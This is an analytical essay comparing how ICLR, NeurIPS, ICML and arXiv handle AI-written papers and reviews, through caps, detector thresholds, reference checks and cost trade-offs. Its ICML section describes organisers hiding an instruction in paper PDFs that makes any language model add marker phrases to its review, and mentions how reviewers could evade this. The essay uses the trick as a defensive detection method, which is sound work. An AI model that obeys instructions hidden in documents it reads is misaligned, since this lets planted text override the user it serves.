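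A cap limits how many papers an author can submit but doesn't make each one more expensive. ICLR introduced two caps for 2027. Nobody may appear on more than 20 papers, or on more than one paper that has no author qualified to review. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no such author, and ICLR accepted them at about half the rate of the others. About 40% of the submissions without a qualified reviewer came from people with several such papers. If those people had two each, the second cap would have removed about 780 papers, or 4% of all submissions. The limit of 20 affects far fewer people, since under 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026.

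The caps have drawbacks, which ICLR admits. They can hold back a newcomer with several good papers, or an established researcher from another field. Experienced researchers could also sell the use of their names, because a paper escapes the stricter cap if one of them is listed as an author without contributing.

Caps can also lead to more rejections than necessary. ICLR rejects excess submissions at random until every author is within the limit. If two authors are each one paper over, rejecting a paper they wrote together brings both within the limit, whereas random selection may reject two papers. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) instead uses optimization to choose which papers to reject, and its title gives the reduction in rejections as up to 19% on 11 years of ICLR data.

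Some venues tie submission limits more closely to quality or repetition. The public administration journal JPART allows three submissions a year, but an author whose first two are rejected without review loses the third. ICML targets "thinly sliced contributions", many papers with small variations on one theme. Authors with related submissions must cite and discuss each of them, and may have them rejected if they don't.

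arXiv has raised the cost of entry. Jones (2026) reports that since January 21, 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, where previously an email address at a reputable institution was enough. For computer science, The Decoder reports that authors of review articles and position papers must show that another venue has accepted them, because many review articles had become little more than annotated bibliographies. These rules are easy to apply, but they favour people with connections, and the second passes the checking on to someone else.

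Audits take the least time of any option in the model. If an audit catches every author who can't explain their own paper, and the penalty is a ban as bad for the author as losing 300 hours, auditing slightly more than 5% of submissions makes a weak paper not worth submitting. For 1,000 submissions at two hours an audit, that takes a little over 100 hours, compared with 12,000 hours of reviewing. Real audits will miss some people and wrongly accuse others, so the rate would have to be higher. But asking "why did you use this dataset?" tests whether the author understands the paper, which is what reviewers need to know.

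### NeurIPS 2026: rejecting papers for machine prose

The third large conference, NeurIPS, chose an origin-based rule for its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. Authors could use AI in their research, but people had to write the paper, using AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. Breaking the rule meant rejection without review.

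The track's chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, argue that AI prose can look polished but depart from what its authors meant, leaving reviewers to work out whether it does (NeurIPS, 2026). Even when the text is sound, they add, it is unclear who deserves credit. They think heavy use of AI in argumentative writing brings the research community little benefit to offset these problems.

The chairs ran the 969 submissions through Pangram 3.3.2, which gave 273 of them (28.2%) a score of 100%, meaning it flagged every window of 250 to 350 words. A window that long can mix human and machine sentences, so the chairs tried shorter ones and tested each size on ten papers that ChatGPT had written.

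| Window size | Submissions scoring 90% or more | ChatGPT-written papers scoring 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 42.7% | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 12.7% | 7 of 10 |

With windows of about 50 words, none of the ten test papers reached 90%, so the chairs chose 100-word windows. The drop from 42.7% to 12.7% is partly because the detector misses more AI text in short passages. But if all the high-scoring submissions had been entirely AI-written, about 30% would still have scored 90% or more, judging by the test papers. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from papers that mixed human and machine writing.

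The chairs also tested how Pangram handles permitted uses. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten papers presented at another conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-5.5 alter them. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permitted edits such as proofreading and light copy-editing, but it did flag clearly forbidden uses, such as a passage written from a one-sentence plan. When a model completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model's share was 20% or less.

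The final decisions combined the score with other evidence.

| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected | 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or several solo papers with at least one above this score | 79 |
| Rejected | 50% or more | The authors declared no AI use, or declared nothing | 22 |
| Asked for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

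In total, NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions (18.4%), normally with no right of appeal. For another 123 (12.7%), authors had until June 15 to prove that they had complied. They had to provide a version history that included the paper before any use of AI, just after the heaviest AI edits and as submitted. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

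The chairs deliberately put the burden of proof on authors. Heavy but responsible AI use often looks the same as breaking the rule, and the chairs think it would be wrong to make the research community do the work of telling them apart. This is reasonable for authors who accepted the rule and chose to use AI, but harder to defend for the 178, who had no ordinary chance to show anything. The published policy had asked for a statement about AI use, not records, so an author who had worked in a single file on a laptop might have had nothing to send.

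Many of the submissions almost certainly contained AI prose. At the default setting, the share of the track's papers that scored 100% rose from 8.2% in 2025 to 28.2% in 2026. None of 159 papers from the 2022 conference scored 50% or more, so academic style doesn't seem to explain the high scores. It is harder to show that a particular paper broke a rule that allows some AI editing.

Ten passages can't show much about how often Pangram wrongly flags permitted edits. If it wrongly flagged 26% of them, it would still pass all ten about 5% of the time. The test can rule out an error rate as high as the 64% that *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found for lightly edited abstracts. Requiring 80% of a paper's windows to be flagged also gives a lot of protection if the errors are scattered, but they may not be. If an author had the same model copy-edit every paragraph in the same way,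 Pangram could make the same error throughout the paper.

The process was also partly circular, because the detector's score was both the reason for suspecting a paper and most of the proof against it. Only about 123 submissions scored 90% or more, so at least 55 of the 178 rejected papers scored lower and were rejected under the further conditions. One of those conditions was that an author had another rejected paper, which might also have been rejected on its Pangram score. Wrong flags can cluster on one writer, so a second flagged paper may have added little evidence. Authors who truthfully declared that they had used no AI were also more exposed to a detector error, because a score of 50% was enough to reject their papers.

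NeurIPS made its announcement before the June deadline and gave no outcomes for the 123 papers. Those outcomes would be the best available check on the threshold. If most authors had produced convincing drafts, rejecting papers with similar scores would look much harder to justify. NeurIPS could also have tested the detector against independent evidence by asking a random sample of the 178 for their drafts.

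### ICML 2026: punishing a broken promise

ICML used much stronger evidence to enforce a rule for reviewers. Reviewers under Policy A could not use language models at all, while those under Policy B could use them to understand a paper and polish a review. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

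Rather than use a general AI detector, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF where a person reading it would not see it. The instruction told any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers chose the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The chance of picking any particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so a review that contains its paper's pair almost certainly came from a model that had read the hidden text. A person also inspected each flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the trick and mentioned it.

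The method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, belonging to the 398 of those reviewers who were reviewing in return for having their own work considered. The penalties were for breaking the agreement, and Agarwal and colleagues say they made no judgment about the quality of the reviews.

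They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole conference at 0.0001, whereas a detector's false positive rate applies to each review it reads. Some of the reviewers also wrote to the organisers to admit what they had done. NeurIPS's method lacks this independent confirmation.

Agarwal and colleagues accept that the method mainly catches people who paste in a PDF and copy out the answer. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in tests, but a reviewer could delete the instruction or rewrite the text, and the trick was publicly known for almost the whole review period. Rejecting papers as a punishment may also have harmed co-authors who had nothing to do with the reviews.

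Policing machine involvement was fair here because the reviewers had another option and had promised not to use machines. Rejecting a reviewer's own paper over a machine-written review would be much harder to justify if the reviewer had made no such promise.

### Punishing the fault itself

ICLR, by contrast, required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models for its 2026 papers, but its rules against false claims, fabricated data and misrepresented results applied "whether or not" they had used one. The organisers threatened to reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. But because detectors make mistakes, they said they would act only when a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as an invented reference.

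Software extracted each submission's references and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign paper's title into English. ICLR therefore had at least three people check every paper with a flagged reference before rejecting it, and let authors appeal. ICLR also ran two AI detectors on the reviews and told the senior reviewers which reviews both detectors had classified as entirely AI-generated. The senior reviewers treated this as one sign of low quality, much like an unusually short review.

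The software's error rate matters much less here than it did at NeurIPS, because anyone can settle a dispute over a reference by looking it up, and an author can send a link to the paper.

For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use. Authors must disclose AI help with hypotheses, proofs, methods and translation, but the policy only recommends disclosing help with drafting or editing. This is nearly the reverse of the NeurIPS rule, which allowed AI in the research and restricted it in the prose. ICLR's rule focuses more on whose ideas the paper contains, though it depends on authors telling the truth.

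arXiv punishes authors who have not checked what a model wrote. Under the penalty it announced in May 2026, a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" of this brings a one-year ban. 404 Media lists examples such as invented references and a leftover note from the chatbot telling the author to fill in real numbers from the experiment. The reasoning is that readers can't trust anything in a paper whose authors didn't read it. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal. After the year is up, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier, some authors must first get their work through peer review elsewhere, typically for three papers, before they can post freely again.

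Co-authors normally share the responsibility, but only if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands of people, arXiv would leave it to the group to identify and punish the member who posted the paper.

Courts apply the same principle to lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 for a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI. The lawyers had broken a decades-old rule that requires them to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing, and it would also have applied if a careless assistant had made up the cases.

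Rules like these catch only a small part of the problem. The Next Web reports that the share of papers with a fabricated citation rose tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026, but even at the later rate, perfect enforcement would have affected under 0.4% of papers. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can police even this much at scale. Authors can also run a reference checker before submitting. This is a better response than buying a humanizer because it ensures that the references are real, but it doesn't add substance to an empty paper.

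### The errors each rule makes

| Rule | Who may be wrongly penalized | Who gets through |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS: no machine prose | Authors whose permitted editing or own style triggers the detector | Authors who put a machine's argument into their own words, or disguise its prose |
| ICML: no AI under Policy A | Co-authors of the reviewer | Reviewers who edit the machine's text |
| ICLR, arXiv and courts: no invented references | Authors whose real reference the checkers can't find | Authors of weak work with real references |
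| ICLR 2027: submission caps | New authors with several good papers | Anyone with one weak paper |

A hypothetical conference that receives 1,000 papers, 300 of them machine-written, can be used to compare the first rule with the third. Authors carefully checked everything in 180 of the machine-written papers, and the other 120 are careless. Among the 700 human-written papers, 70 are careless. The detector catches 90% of machine prose and wrongly flags 0.1% of human prose. Invented references appear in 30 of the careless machine-written papers and 5 of the careless human-written ones.

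| | Careless papers rejected (of 190) | Careful papers rejected (of 810) |
|---|---|---|
| No machine prose | 108 | 163 |
| No invented references | 35 | 0 |

The rule against machine prose stops 73 more careless papers, which saves reviewers 876 hours at 12 hours a paper. It also rejects 163 careful papers, so reviewers save about 5 hours for each careful paper rejected. Most authors would lose far more than 5 hours from a rejection that sends them to the next conference months later.

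The NeurIPS chairs could reply that the careful authors knew the rule and could have written their papers themselves. If the conference announces the rule early and enforces it predictably, most of them will do so, and fewer careful papers will be rejected. This reply is strongest when the writing is much of the contribution, as in a position paper. It is weaker when a paper's value lies in an experiment, especially if the author is working in a second language and the rule doesn't exempt translation.

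A third option is for editors to read the papers. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026), a journal editor, describes three recent requests to review papers that Munger judged to be largely AI-generated. Each journal required authors to disclose AI use, but none of the disclosures was complete. The editors replied that they would not or could not act, beyond letting Munger raise the concern in a critical review. Munger may have been wrong about who wrote the papers, since most people are poor judges of that, but an editor can reject a bad paper without knowing whether AI wrote it.

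This takes time but is feasible for a conference track. In 2025, before it used a detector, NeurIPS rejected 140 of 657 position papers (21%) without full review because they didn't meet the track's content criteria, and it considered each one twice. A year later, it rejected a slightly smaller share, 18.4%, for machine prose.
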